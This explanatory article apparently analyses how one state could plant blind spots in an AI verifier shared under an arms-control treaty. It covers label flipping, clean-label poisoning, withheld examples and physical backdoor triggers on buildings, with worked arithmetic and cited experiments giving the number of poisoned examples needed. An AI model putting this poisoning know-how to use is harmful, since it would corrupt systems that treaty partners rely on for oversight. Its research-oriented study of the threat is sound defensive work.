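# Planted blind spots in a shared AI verifier: poisoned training data and patches from rival states

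## What is a planted blind spot in a shared verifier?

States that sign an agreement usually want to check that the others keep it. Diplomats call this verification, and its methods range from satellite photographs to factory inspections. An AI verifier would do part of this work by examining evidence such as images, sensor records or logs and reporting whether an activity breaks the agreement. Rival states share a verifier when they rely on the same system. A planted blind spot is a kind of violation that a state deliberately made the verifier miss when helping to build or update it.

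Suppose states A and B have promised to declare every large data centre on their territory, and they share a model that searches thermal images and power records for undeclared sites. The model is due for an update, for which the two states together supply 100,000 labelled examples. Only A builds river-cooled data centres, which look different from other sites in a thermal image because their waste heat leaves in the water instead of through fans on the roof. If A can make the updated model miss river-cooled sites, it can build them without declaring them while B keeps receiving clean reports from a system it helped to make.

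As far as public sources up to mid-2026 show, nobody has built such a verifier. Evidence about planted blind spots therefore comes from related fields, mainly machine-learning security, software security and nuclear arms control, and only partly applies to a treaty setting.

### Who has proposed one

Verification between rivals has long been difficult because the state under inspection does not want the other side to see its secrets. A neutral inspector who saw everything and published only a verdict would solve this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) starts from that ideal but sets it aside because major powers would find it extremely difficult to agree on an inspector they all trust. A machine might serve as the inspector instead.

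Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how that could work. Two parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree in advance on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all the data of the party under inspection and requests anything that looks important and missing. It then reports its conclusions to both parties, along with an estimate of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort the result. The auditor's servers delete the data. Forethought names international coordination as an area where poor monitoring currently blocks agreements. It also concedes that the really useful versions may need very high reliability, and suggests starting with more modest jobs such as legal audits, financial audits and supply-chain checks.

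In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin asked Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, how the United States and China could both rely on one model without fearing that its makers had rigged it. Shulman thought the problem would be fairly easy once AI is a mature technology, because each side could then train its own model from textbook knowledge. The problem is harder before then, when one state is well ahead. The lagging state cannot assess the leader's model properly, and the leader may refuse to hand the model over because it is the source of its bargaining power.

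Shulman drew a comparison with commercial software. If Windows contained hidden entry points for American intelligence, Russian or Chinese experts could search the program and might find one, but they could not be sure of finding them all. Wiblin suggested that both sides might inspect all the training data and repeat the training themselves. Shulman called this too optimistic. People have deliberately added vulnerabilities to open-source projects that anyone could read, so even a full record of every change and every team meeting might not be enough, though each extra record gives a cheat another place to make a mistake. He also extended the worry to AI that several states develop together under a treaty, which should not betray the joint project on behalf of one member. A planted blind spot would be such a betrayal.

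A small working prototype now exists for lower-stakes uses. *Auditor in a Box* (2026) presents a language model that runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off region of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. The two parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, steps and outputs. Neither can read the other's raw data, and any change to the code shows up at once. This protects the parties in many ways, but not against a planted blind spot. The hardware guarantees only that the agreed program ran, so it would run a compromised model exactly as agreed. The design assumes that the model answers honestly, at least on the kinds of input its training covered.

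The prototype's appeals process has a similar gap. *Auditor in a Box* recommends a sensitive classifier that errs towards false alarms, because a wrongly accused party can produce the evidence that clears it. That reasoning is sound for false alarms, but nobody appeals against a miss, because the state that profits from it does not want to complain and the other state does not know it happened.

Much of the current engineering work does not use a learned judge. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot, still in progress in mid-2026, that taps the network traffic of a rack of AI chips and recomputes some of the work to check it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps, repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Comparing one computation with another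 leaves less to interpretation, but it requires equipment on machines at known locations, so it cannot find a site that A never declared.

For that job B needs outside evidence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list satellite imagery among the techniques a state can use without the other's cooperation, and they say such techniques can reveal investment in power infrastructure. (They use "Verifier" for the state that does the checking; here the word means the machine.) They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after about five years of serious effort, mainly through special hardware inside declared sites. Searching a whole country's thermal images and power records for undeclared sites is a recognition task, so a trained model is the obvious tool.

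### How the parties would train, test and update it

The core of such a model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its answer to any input. To set the weights, the parties collect examples that each pair an input with a label. For A and B, an input might be a thermal image of one site with a year of its power records, and the label is the right answer for that site, either "data centre" or "something else".

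During training, a program feeds an example to the model, compares its answer with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to move the answer closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. If all goes well, the finished model also gives right answers for sites that were in nobody's collection, provided they resemble sites that were. The labels are the program's only information about the right answers, so it shifts the weights towards a wrong label just as it would towards a right one.

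A verifier needs updates because the cases it examines may stop resembling its training data. Builders adopt new designs, and satellites carry new cameras with a different resolution or response to heat. A state that wants to hide a data centre might put it under a greenhouse or spread its power use over several meters. *Auditor in a Box* treats unfamiliar input as one of three basic problems for such auditors, since a model may behave oddly on cases far from its training. An update is a new version of the verifier, which the parties make by further training, by changing its code, or both. Further training adjusts the present weights on fresh examples, which takes much less computation than training from scratch.

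Those fresh examples come from contributors, the states or bodies that provide examples, labels, code or weight changes for an update. For some kinds of site, only one contributor may have first-hand knowledge. B can photograph A's riverbanks from orbit, but only A knows for certain which buildings along them hold servers. A is therefore best placed to teach the model about river-cooled sites, but it has a reason not to.

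The parties would test each update before adopting it by running the updated model on a challenge set of labelled cases kept out of training. They would look for false positives, where the verifier classifies permitted activity as a violation, and false negatives, where it classifies a violation as permitted activity. They might agree, for example, to reject any update that misses more than 5 per cent of the undeclared data centres in the challenge set.

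A rule like that sounds strict, but an average can hide a great deal. Suppose that river-cooled sites make up 2 per cent of the undeclared data centres in the set, and that the updated model misses every one of them while missing 3 per cent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

0.02 × 1.00 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494,

or just under 5 per cent, and the update passes. If the set happens to contain no river-cooled sites at all, the measured rate is 3 per cent and there is nothing to see. These figures are as invented as A and B, but the arithmetic holds for any small group of cases: the average moves only by the group's share of the test.

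### What the contributor wants

A is a party to the agreement and sits on the committees, and the others expect it to contribute data. It wants the updated verifier to give a false negative on its own undeclared sites. It also wants the verifier to work well on everything else, because one that performed badly in general would fail the acceptance test, and because A may sincerely want to catch B.

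A state that plants a blind spot also wants deniability. It can hardly hide its involvement, since the other parties know who supplied each example in a shared update, but it can deny that it acted on purpose. Large collections of labelled images contain honest mistakes, and a mislabelled warehouse by a river looks like another one. *Auditor in a Box* also assumes that each side may try to push the system off course but doesn't want to be caught doing so.

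A could have large resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threat model in which states may spend billions of dollars to subvert verification. A also knows things B does not, including the true use of every building on its territory and what it plans to build next. If both parties hold a copy of the current model, A can privately test which of its sites the model already handles poorly. But A does not write B's examples, and in a sensible arrangement it neither runs the training alone nor sees the whole challenge set. How much this constrains A depends on the defences around the update.

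A planted blind spot is an example of what Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call model subversion, which embeds particular behaviours in an AI system so that its own output serves the attacker. Model sabotage, by contrast, makes the system worse at its work, for example less capable or less efficient. Banerjee and Aarne regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect, because ordinary performance monitoring picks up the loss. Sabotage would gain A little beyond delay, since B would see the falling scores and refuse the update.

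They describe three grades of subversion. The mildest is a systematic political bias. The second is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The gravest is a secret loyalty, in which a more capable future model would scheme for the attacker without any trigger. One of their backdoor examples is close to the treaty case. An autonomous drone works normally until its cameras detect a certain visual marker, and then it fails to engage the target. In the treaty case, the verifier takes the place of the drone, and a painted pattern on A's roofs takes the place of the marker.

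A blindness to all river-cooled sites fits the scheme less neatly. It needs no trigger and appears every time such a site comes up, much as a political bias does. Banerjee and Aarne think this consistency makes political bias straightforward to detect, since evaluators only need to ask the model repeatedly about sensitive subjects. But those evaluators already know which subjects are sensitive. B may not know that the cooling method is worth asking about, in which case the consistency of the error won't help B find it.

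### Would a state really try it?

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems, citing their strategic incentives, large budgets, and record of operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They argue that the risk of attribution deters states, because being identified damages diplomatic relations and may bring retaliation. A contributor that can pass off its interference as clerical error has less reason to fear these consequences.

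In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should poison the data used to train the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. Data poisoning means supplying or altering training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. Conti proposes doing this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. Such action needs a presidential finding and notice to Congress, but the government does not publicly acknowledge its role. In his example, enemy drones that classify military vehicles misidentify American ones. He notes that corrupted data may make such errors more likely without ensuring them. He also warns that rivals are developing the same methods and that American systems, which draw on open, commercial and foreign data, are exposed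 to them.

This is one officer's opinion, not a statement of policy, and his targets are a rival's weapons, not an instrument that both sides have agreed to use. Unlike poisoning an enemy's drone, poisoning a shared verifier would betray a treaty partner, and some states might hesitate to do that. But it would be easier in practice. Conti thinks that a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme offers the best chance of success, but that this is also the most difficult and risky method. Banerjee and Aarne write that in the later stages of training, where most data comes from private sources, an attacker generally needs insider access to tamper with the data, but an insider can study the filters and shape the data to get past them. In a shared update, A has much of that access by right, because sending data is part of the agreement.

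Some people who want rivals to cooperate share this concern. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a state could place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. In particular, a partner might covertly insert "verification backdoors" into a verification mechanism and so feign compliance whenever it is in use. They still judge research on verification mechanisms to be one of the less difficult areas for cooperation, partly because the parties can restrict it to information that all of them already hold. They suggest guarding against backdoors through open development, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

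That remedy suits ordinary software better than a trained model. Outsiders can read a program line by line and work out what each line is for, but they cannot read a model's weights that way. Banerjee and Aarne observe that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned examples become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. Open development would still let outsiders read the training examples, but they could not easily check the facts behind A's labels for its own sites.

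A can plant the blind spot in several ways. It can give its river-cooled sites wrong labels, such as "water-treatment works", so that training moves the model towards the wrong answer. It can label everything it supplies truthfully but leave those sites out, so that the model isn't trained on them. It can add a hidden trigger to some of its examples, so that training ties a small visual feature to the answer "permitted", and later put that feature on real buildings. Or it can contribute a patch (a change to code, settings or model weights) that makes the verifier discard or misread evidence that would reveal the sites.

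## How can examples make a model miss one kind of activity without a trigger?

A's river-cooled data centres already look distinctive, so A does not have to mark them with a secret signal. It only has to get the updated model to connect that look with the wrong answer. Researchers call a naturally occurring group of similar cases, such as all sites of one design, a subpopulation. A can try to make the model miss a subpopulation by giving false labels, leaving sites out, or supplying truthfully labelled examples that it has altered or chosen for their effect on the model.

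### False labels on one kind of site

Suppose the 100,000 examples in the update include 400 river-cooled data centres. B has identified 40 of them through its own intelligence work and labels them correctly. A supplies the other 360 and labels them "ordinary industry". In this attack, called label flipping, A changes the labels but not the images.

A's 360 false examples make up 0.36 per cent of the 100,000 examples in the whole collection, but 90 per cent of the 400 examples of river-cooled sites, and the second share matters far more.

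To see why, take a model that can tell river-cooled sites from all others but not from one another. It gives each of them the same probability p of being a data centre. A standard training rule charges a penalty of −ln p for every such site with the label "data centre" and −ln(1 − p) for every one with the label "ordinary industry", so confident wrong answers cost the most. The average penalty over the 400 sites is

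−0.1 ln p − 0.9 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.1. Training therefore settles on a 10 per cent chance that a river-cooled site is a data centre, and a verifier that raises the alarm at 50 per cent lets all of them through. The other 99,600 examples do not enter the formula. B could ask for an alarm at 5 per cent, but then every slightly doubtful warehouse would set it off too, and A could push p lower by sending more false examples.

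*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general result for models that decide group by group. If the smallest group makes up a share w of n honest examples, an attacker can overturn the model's answer on that group by adding fewer than 2wn examples, with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). If B's 40 sites are the smallest group, wn is 40, so fewer than 80 false examples would almost certainly be enough, and A has 360.

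Real networks decide group by group only to a degree, so Jagielski and colleagues also ran the attack. They trained the victim model on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and gave the attacker a different 25,000. The attacker never saw the victim model's training data or weights. It sorted its own pictures into 100 clusters of similar ones, picked a cluster, and added pictures from it to the victim's training set under one wrong label. The researchers then measured errors on new pictures from the same cluster to see whether the model had learned a false rule about the group or only memorised the planted pictures.

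Adding 126 pictures to a large network's training set (about 0.5 per cent of the set) led to an error rate of 74 per cent on one cluster. Adding 29 pictures to a collection of 7,000 face photographs raised the error rate on one group by 50 percentage points. Accuracy outside the target group typically fell by about 1.5 points or less, although it fell by 2.9 points for one face model.

They varied the ratio of false to honest examples within the group from 0.5 to 2. In the five worst-hit clusters on the large CIFAR-10 network, error rose by an average of 29 points at a ratio of 0.5, 62 at 1 and 63 at 2. On film reviews, the worst-hit cluster for a large language model lost 5, 20 and 51 points of accuracy at the same three ratios. More false examples usually did more damage, but not always, and no group fell to zero accuracy. A's ratio is 9, far above the range they tested, so it would be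 rash to extrapolate from these results that the model would miss every case.

Model size also matters. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,626 attacks of this kind on models that classify personal records, online comments and photographs of celebrities, and the attacks generally did more damage to larger models. Larger models can draw a more flexible decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another. In a toy example with two-dimensional points, honest points from neighbouring groups kept a simple model's boundary almost where it had been, while a larger network could bend its boundary around the poisoned group without moving it for the neighbours.

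The contrast was starkest for a group of 314 harmless comments about Buddhists, which is close in size to A's 400 sites. The smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy on that group, and a larger one lost 82. The parties would want a large model because it can learn rare designs, but the same flexibility lets it learn a false rule about one of them.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail made spam filters markedly worse at detecting it. Like a verifier, a spam filter must pick out a few bad cases among many innocent ones. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), attackers who rewrote labels only during the last two passes over the training data redirected one cluster almost perfectly and left the rest alone. But they used tampered training software, which gives an attacker much more control than A has when it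 only sends data.

### Why the overall score barely moves

River-cooled sites make up only 0.4 per cent of the test examples here, so errors on them can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. If accuracy on everything else stayed the same, a model that scored 95 per cent before the update would still score at least 94.6 per cent after it. Two training runs can easily differ by that much without any tampering.

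The blind spot may even raise the model's test score. Suppose the parties test the model on a random tenth of the contributed examples, held back from training. That tenth contains about 40 river-cooled sites, of which 36 carry A's false label. The compromised model answers "ordinary industry" for all 40, so it matches the labels on 36 of them. A model that recognised every river-cooled data centre would match only 4. Across 10,000 test cases, the compromised model therefore scores 0.32 percentage points higher. This happens because the test measures agreement with the contributors' labels, and A supplied nearly all the labels for river-cooled sites.

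Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, states the same limit as a formal bound and illustrates it with sensor data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its dataset is small, with about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars account for 84.4 per cent of the recordings and trucks for 2.7 per cent. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5 per cent of all the recordings but about 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The resulting model classified 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6 per cent, the same as without the relabelling.

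The effect is surprisingly strong, given the arithmetic above and the fact that nearly three quarters of the training trucks kept their correct label. Dahme suggests that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the model to learn a coherent representation of them. Alternatively, the model may have been poor at recognising trucks even without poisoning. The clean model scored only about three points above the 84.4 per cent that a program would get by answering "car" every time.

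There are other reasons for caution. If the clean model recognised trucks well, missing nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the measured accuracy did not fall. The clean model rarely misclassified trucks as cars, but it may have misclassified them as buses, and the preprint does not report what share it classified correctly. Dahme also reports 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning rate, although the training set contained only about 182. The experiment does show that a model can stop detecting a rare class while its overall accuracy stays level, but it is weak evidence that 48 labels would have the same effect on a verifier that recognises the class well.

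Dahme also tested a trigger by adding a visible patch to the altered recordings' spectrograms, the images of sound that the model reads. The model missed 94.9 per cent of test trucks whether or not the patch was present. Dahme argues that the same weakness affects thermal cameras, where someone could relabel a few pedestrians as background, but did not test this.

### True labels on altered images

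False labels are risky for A because each one gives B an image of an undeclared data centre, along with A's own claim that the building is something else. If B later learns what a few of these buildings are, A will find it hard to explain the pattern as honest error.

Clean-label poisoning avoids this, because every label is correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gave the early demonstration. The attack relies on a difference between what people see and what a network uses. The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws the decision boundary among those numbers. Shafahi and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a dog picture so that its features resembled those of one particular fish. The picture still looked like the same dog, so an honest labeller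 would call it a dog. Training on it moves the boundary so that its features fall on the dog side, and the untouched picture of the fish, whose features are close by, ends up on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated this with 1,099 different target pictures. Each time, they added one altered image to 1,800 honest ones and retrained only the last layer. The attack worked every time, and average accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent. They warn that a perfect success rate is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost anything.

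When training adjusted every layer of a smaller network, a single altered image no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the altered image's features again resembled those of its own class, and the network still classified the target correctly. About 50 altered images, each blended with a faint copy of the target, raised the success rate to around 60 per cent. If A and B retrain only the verifier's last layer, the update takes less computing and time, but on this evidence it is also far easier to poison than one that adjusts the whole model.

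These attackers knew the model and its weights, but not the training data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) produced altered images that also worked on models the attacker had never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) claimed the first success against networks trained from scratch.

Later tests have made the method look less dependable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked 100 pictures of aeroplanes, trying to make a model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The attacks succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average, but results varied widely. In 59 per cent of cases the attack worked in every trial, and in 17 per cent it worked less than 40 per cent of the time. The best predictor of success was how steadily a clean model classified the target during training. Attacks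 succeeded 47 per cent of the time on aeroplanes that clean models almost always got right, and 94 per cent of the time on those where the models wavered.

A could use this by picking targets on which its copy of the current model is unsure, but it would have to alter many examples. Xu and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the training data to change the answer for a single picture, and the same share of A and B's update would be 1,000 examples. On dog pictures, which are comparatively easy to poison, altering only 0.1 per cent cut success to 26 per cent for the steadiest targets and 66 per cent for the least steady. All of this assumes an attacker who knows the training data and the model design, and Xu and colleagues note that success drops severely without that knowledge.

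A would also need the verifier to misread more than one picture, since new images of the same buildings would arrive every season and A may own dozens of them. Jagielski and colleagues tested something closer to this by aiming an existing clean-label attack at 30 pictures at once, using 500 altered images. When the 30 came from one cluster of similar pictures, the attack changed the answer for 13 per cent of them on average, compared with 7 per cent when they were chosen at random. The best of the 24 attempts reached 95 per cent. A shared appearance therefore helps the attack, but the average result would leave most of A's sites visible.

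*PoiCGAN* (2026) describes the trade-off similarly for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. It finds that clean-label attacks usually don't achieve high success rates because the planted features are not distinct enough, and that label flipping makes the compromised model behave conspicuously. The paper proposes its own attack that combines the two, so it has some reason to stress the faults of each.

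### Sites that A leaves out

A can also send no examples of its river-cooled sites. No published experiment seems to have tested a contributor deliberately withholding examples of its own concealment, so the case for this method rests on what researchers know about rare groups in general. Gupta and colleagues draw on theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman showing that a model often has to memorise rare cases to do well, because many groups appear in the data only once. Without those few examples, the model has nothing to memorise and must judge a river-cooled data centre by the most similar sites in its training data, which might be paper mills or water-treatment works.

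Withholding examples is less effective than mislabelling them when the other side has examples of its own. If A withholds its 360 sites, B's 40 remain, all correctly labelled, and p in the simple model above moves towards 1. Forty examples may be too few for a real network to learn the design reliably, but nothing in the data contradicts them.

A can change that using only real, correctly labelled examples, so an auditor who checked all of A's labels would find no error. Suppose A sends 360 examples of water-treatment works that also release warm water into a river. If the model cannot distinguish these from river-cooled data centres, it is again trained on 40 examples with one label and 360 with the other, and p returns to 0.1.

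The plan depends on how alike the two kinds of building are. If their power records differ, a flexible model can learn to separate them, and B's 40 examples then determine how it classifies data centres. A would therefore have to choose the works that most resemble its data centres. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues, who altered images, A would use real photographs, so there would be no tampering to detect. It is not known how well this would work against a modern network.

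Omission is also the easiest method to deny. A state can say that it has no such buildings, or that their appearance is a military secret. An agreement could make omission a breach by requiring each party to supply examples of every design it uses, but B could enforce that only for designs it already knew about.

### What A has to predict

A chooses its examples before it knows what B will send. If B has quietly collected 360 river-cooled sites instead of 40, its honest examples equal A's false ones in number, and p is 0.5. With two honest examples for every false one, p rises to 0.67 and the simple model predicts no misses, but Jagielski and colleagues measured an average rise in error of 29 points in their five worst clusters at that ratio. B would therefore need well over 720 honest examples to be reasonably safe against 360 false ones. Examples from third parties would count towards that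 total, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites evidence that combining many contributions can dilute false labels until they have little effect.

A also has to know which sites the model will treat as a group. When the attackers in Jagielski and colleagues' study formed their clusters with a different network from the victim's, the increase in error shrank to 15 or 16 points. A would probably know the design of a verifier it helped to build, so this obstacle may be smaller for a treaty partner than for an outsider.

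The headline results also come from the most vulnerable of 100 clusters, which the researchers identified afterward. Groups that people defined in advance lost less. On one face model with twice as many false examples as honest ones, the five worst groups by age and race lost an average of 19 points, against 34 for the five worst clusters. Gupta and colleagues found that the smallest groups in their comments and photographs lost an average of only 4 and 9 points, even under heavy poisoning, because the model did not extend the false label to the rest of the group. River-cooled sites are a category that people defined, and it is uncertain whether a thermal-image model would treat them as a distinct group. None of these experiments used satellite or thermal images of buildings.

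Unlike the researchers' attackers, a state can choose what to build. It could test several designs on its copy of the current model, see which ones the model groups together, and build only those.

Even then a partial blind spot might not be enough. The strongest CIFAR-10 result had an error rate of 0.74. If the verifier misses each river-cooled site with that probability, and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten undeclared sites escape detection is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. At Dahme's rate of 95.7 per cent, it is about 64 per cent. Sites of one design would tend to be missed or caught together, so A's real chance of hiding all ten would be higher than either figure.

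## How does a hidden trigger work, and how few examples does it take?

When A mislabels its river-cooled sites, its false labels compete with B's correct ones. A backdoor avoids this by using a feature that no other contributor's buildings have, such as a row of bare metal strips across the roof, which look cold in a thermal image. A supplies examples of data centres with these strips, labelled "ordinary industry". B has no pictures of striped roofs, so nothing in the collection contradicts these labels. After the update, A fits the strips to any site it wants to hide.

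### How the model learns the link

A very simple verifier is enough to show the mechanism. Its score for "data centre" is

z = e − wt,

where e sums up the ordinary evidence (size, heat, power use), t is 1 if the roof has strips and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that the model gives to the strips. The model turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Before the update w is 0, because nothing in earlier training made strips matter. A data centre with e = 4 therefore gets a probability of 98 per cent with or without them.

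Each training step changes w according to how much w contributed to the error on the current example. If the roof has no strips, t is 0, so w did not affect the answer and does not change. If the example is a striped data centre with the false label, the step raises w by ηp, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If η is 0.1 and correctly labelled examples keep e at 4, about 50 falsely labelled examples raise w to 4. A striped data centre then gets a probability of 50 per cent, and more falsely labelled examples lower it further.

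The number of examples without strips does not affect this calculation. Whether there are a thousand or a million, the model would judge sites without strips exactly as before. The success of the label-flipping attack depended on A's share of the group, and here that share is always 100 per cent.

To detect the strip in a roof pattern, a real network has to be trained to use weights that already do other work. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that this is possible. They imagined a customer who sends training data and a network design to an outside firm and gets back a trained model. Because the customer has fixed the design, a dishonest firm can't add a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first, so one network has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training pictures, added the trigger to the copies, gave them a false label, and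 trained the network on the copies and the original pictures together.

They began with handwritten digits, and one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in a corner. They tested 90 versions of the attack, one for each way of passing one digit off as another. In every version, the network gave the planted answer on at least 99.91 per cent of marked test images, and its error on unmarked images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

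The better-known experiment used 8,612 photographs of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90 per cent of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, and about 94 per cent of those with the bomb or the flower. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87 and 90 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a network trained on clean data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

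In one layer of one of these networks, they found three groups of neurons (the small units that pass numbers from layer to layer) that became active only when the trigger was in view. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. These groups did much the same job as w in the simple verifier.

The separation was not perfect, though. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88 to 76 per cent, but average accuracy over all three classes fell by only 3 points. A tester who checked each class separately would have seen that something was wrong, but not what. Gu and colleagues' attacker also had more power than A, since it ran the training and could adjust the settings.

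### Marks on real buildings

A state can decide what its own buildings look like, but it can't edit the pictures that another state's satellite takes, which rules out some of the least visible triggers. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) blends a trigger into an aerial image so faintly that a person may see no difference. It criticises the first backdoor attack on satellite images for pasting in an easily spotted white square of 25 by 25 pixels. State A could use the fainter method to prepare its training examples, but it couldn't add the same pattern to B's later pictures. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reports that early experiments on pictures of land use and road quality found backdoors to be a serious threat to satellite image classifiers.

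A trigger that is a physical object on the ground appears in everybody's pictures. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online, to hide people from object detectors, models that draw a box around each thing they recognise. The researchers filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in others, and drew boxes around everybody except the person wearing the blue shirt. They added about 500 of these images to a standard collection, making up about 3 per cent of the training set.

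They then filmed new people in 17 short videos, including scenes in a corridor, at a car park entrance and on a crowded basketball court. On average, three detectors missed the wearer in at least 90 per cent of frames in every kind of scene, and in at least 98 per cent in the open. On ordinary test pictures, these detectors found people about as well as detectors that had not been tampered with.

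The shirt hid its wearer only when both its colour and its bear were in view. The detectors found people wearing the same shirt in other colours, and found the wearer again when the bear was out of sight. A two-part mark like this is unlikely to appear by chance on somebody else's building or in a test set. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar design for language models, a backdoor that needs several triggers at once and so stays inactive while the developer tests the model.

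Distance and lighting mattered most, because they determine how clearly the camera captures the shirt. Another 50 training images, shot in poor light or from far away, raised one detector's average miss rate from 86 to 98 per cent. A would need strips wide enough for a satellite's sensor to resolve, and would want examples from different seasons. A new camera with a different response to heat might stop the trigger from working. Angles should be less of a problem, because satellites usually look down. *DETOUR* (2026), which also attacks object detectors, counts a trigger's ability to work from several viewpoints and anywhere in the picture as a mark of a practical attack.

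The same altered images made the wearer vanish in only 14 per cent of frames when the detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues explain that this detector treats a person without a box as background and trains on a random sample of the background, so it seldom learned from the wearer. They reached 94 per cent only by changing the training procedure itself, which A could not do if the parties ran the update together. Gu and colleagues did backdoor a Faster R-CNN, but to make it misname a sign, which is easier than making it overlook one. A and B's choice of detector could therefore matter as much as their checks on the data.

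Some published success rates may overstate how well the attacks work. *BadDet+* (2026) argues that earlier work often measured disappearance with a general accuracy score, which also falls when a detector draws a box in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues checked the wearer's own box, but they counted the wearer as having vanished whenever that box's overlap with the correct one scored below one half. A badly placed box could therefore count as a disappearance, even though a human inspector would still investigate a building marked with one.

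The share of poisoned data also seems to matter in this work. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports a success rate of 90 per cent when half the training images were poisoned, 85 per cent when 5 per cent were, and 58 per cent when 1 per cent were. But a smaller share also means fewer poisoned images, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the share or the number made the difference.

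### The same 250 documents at every size

To separate the two, a researcher has to hold the number of poisoned examples fixed while the honest data grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The trigger was a short tag, and the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after it. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the tag and then several hundred random tokens.

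The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

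The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes showed rises above 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

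Souly and colleagues also tested a different planted behaviour. They took a model with 6.9 billion weights halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger, with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share of the data. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were bunched together. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, as the simple verifier does.

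The experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, most closely resemble an update to a verifier. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the switch to German worked more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

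They also fitted a formula to the Llama results. With n examples in the collection, β of them poisoned, the success rate is roughly

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

For any given success rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four to the number of poisoned examples required. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so theirs describes little beyond the range they tested.

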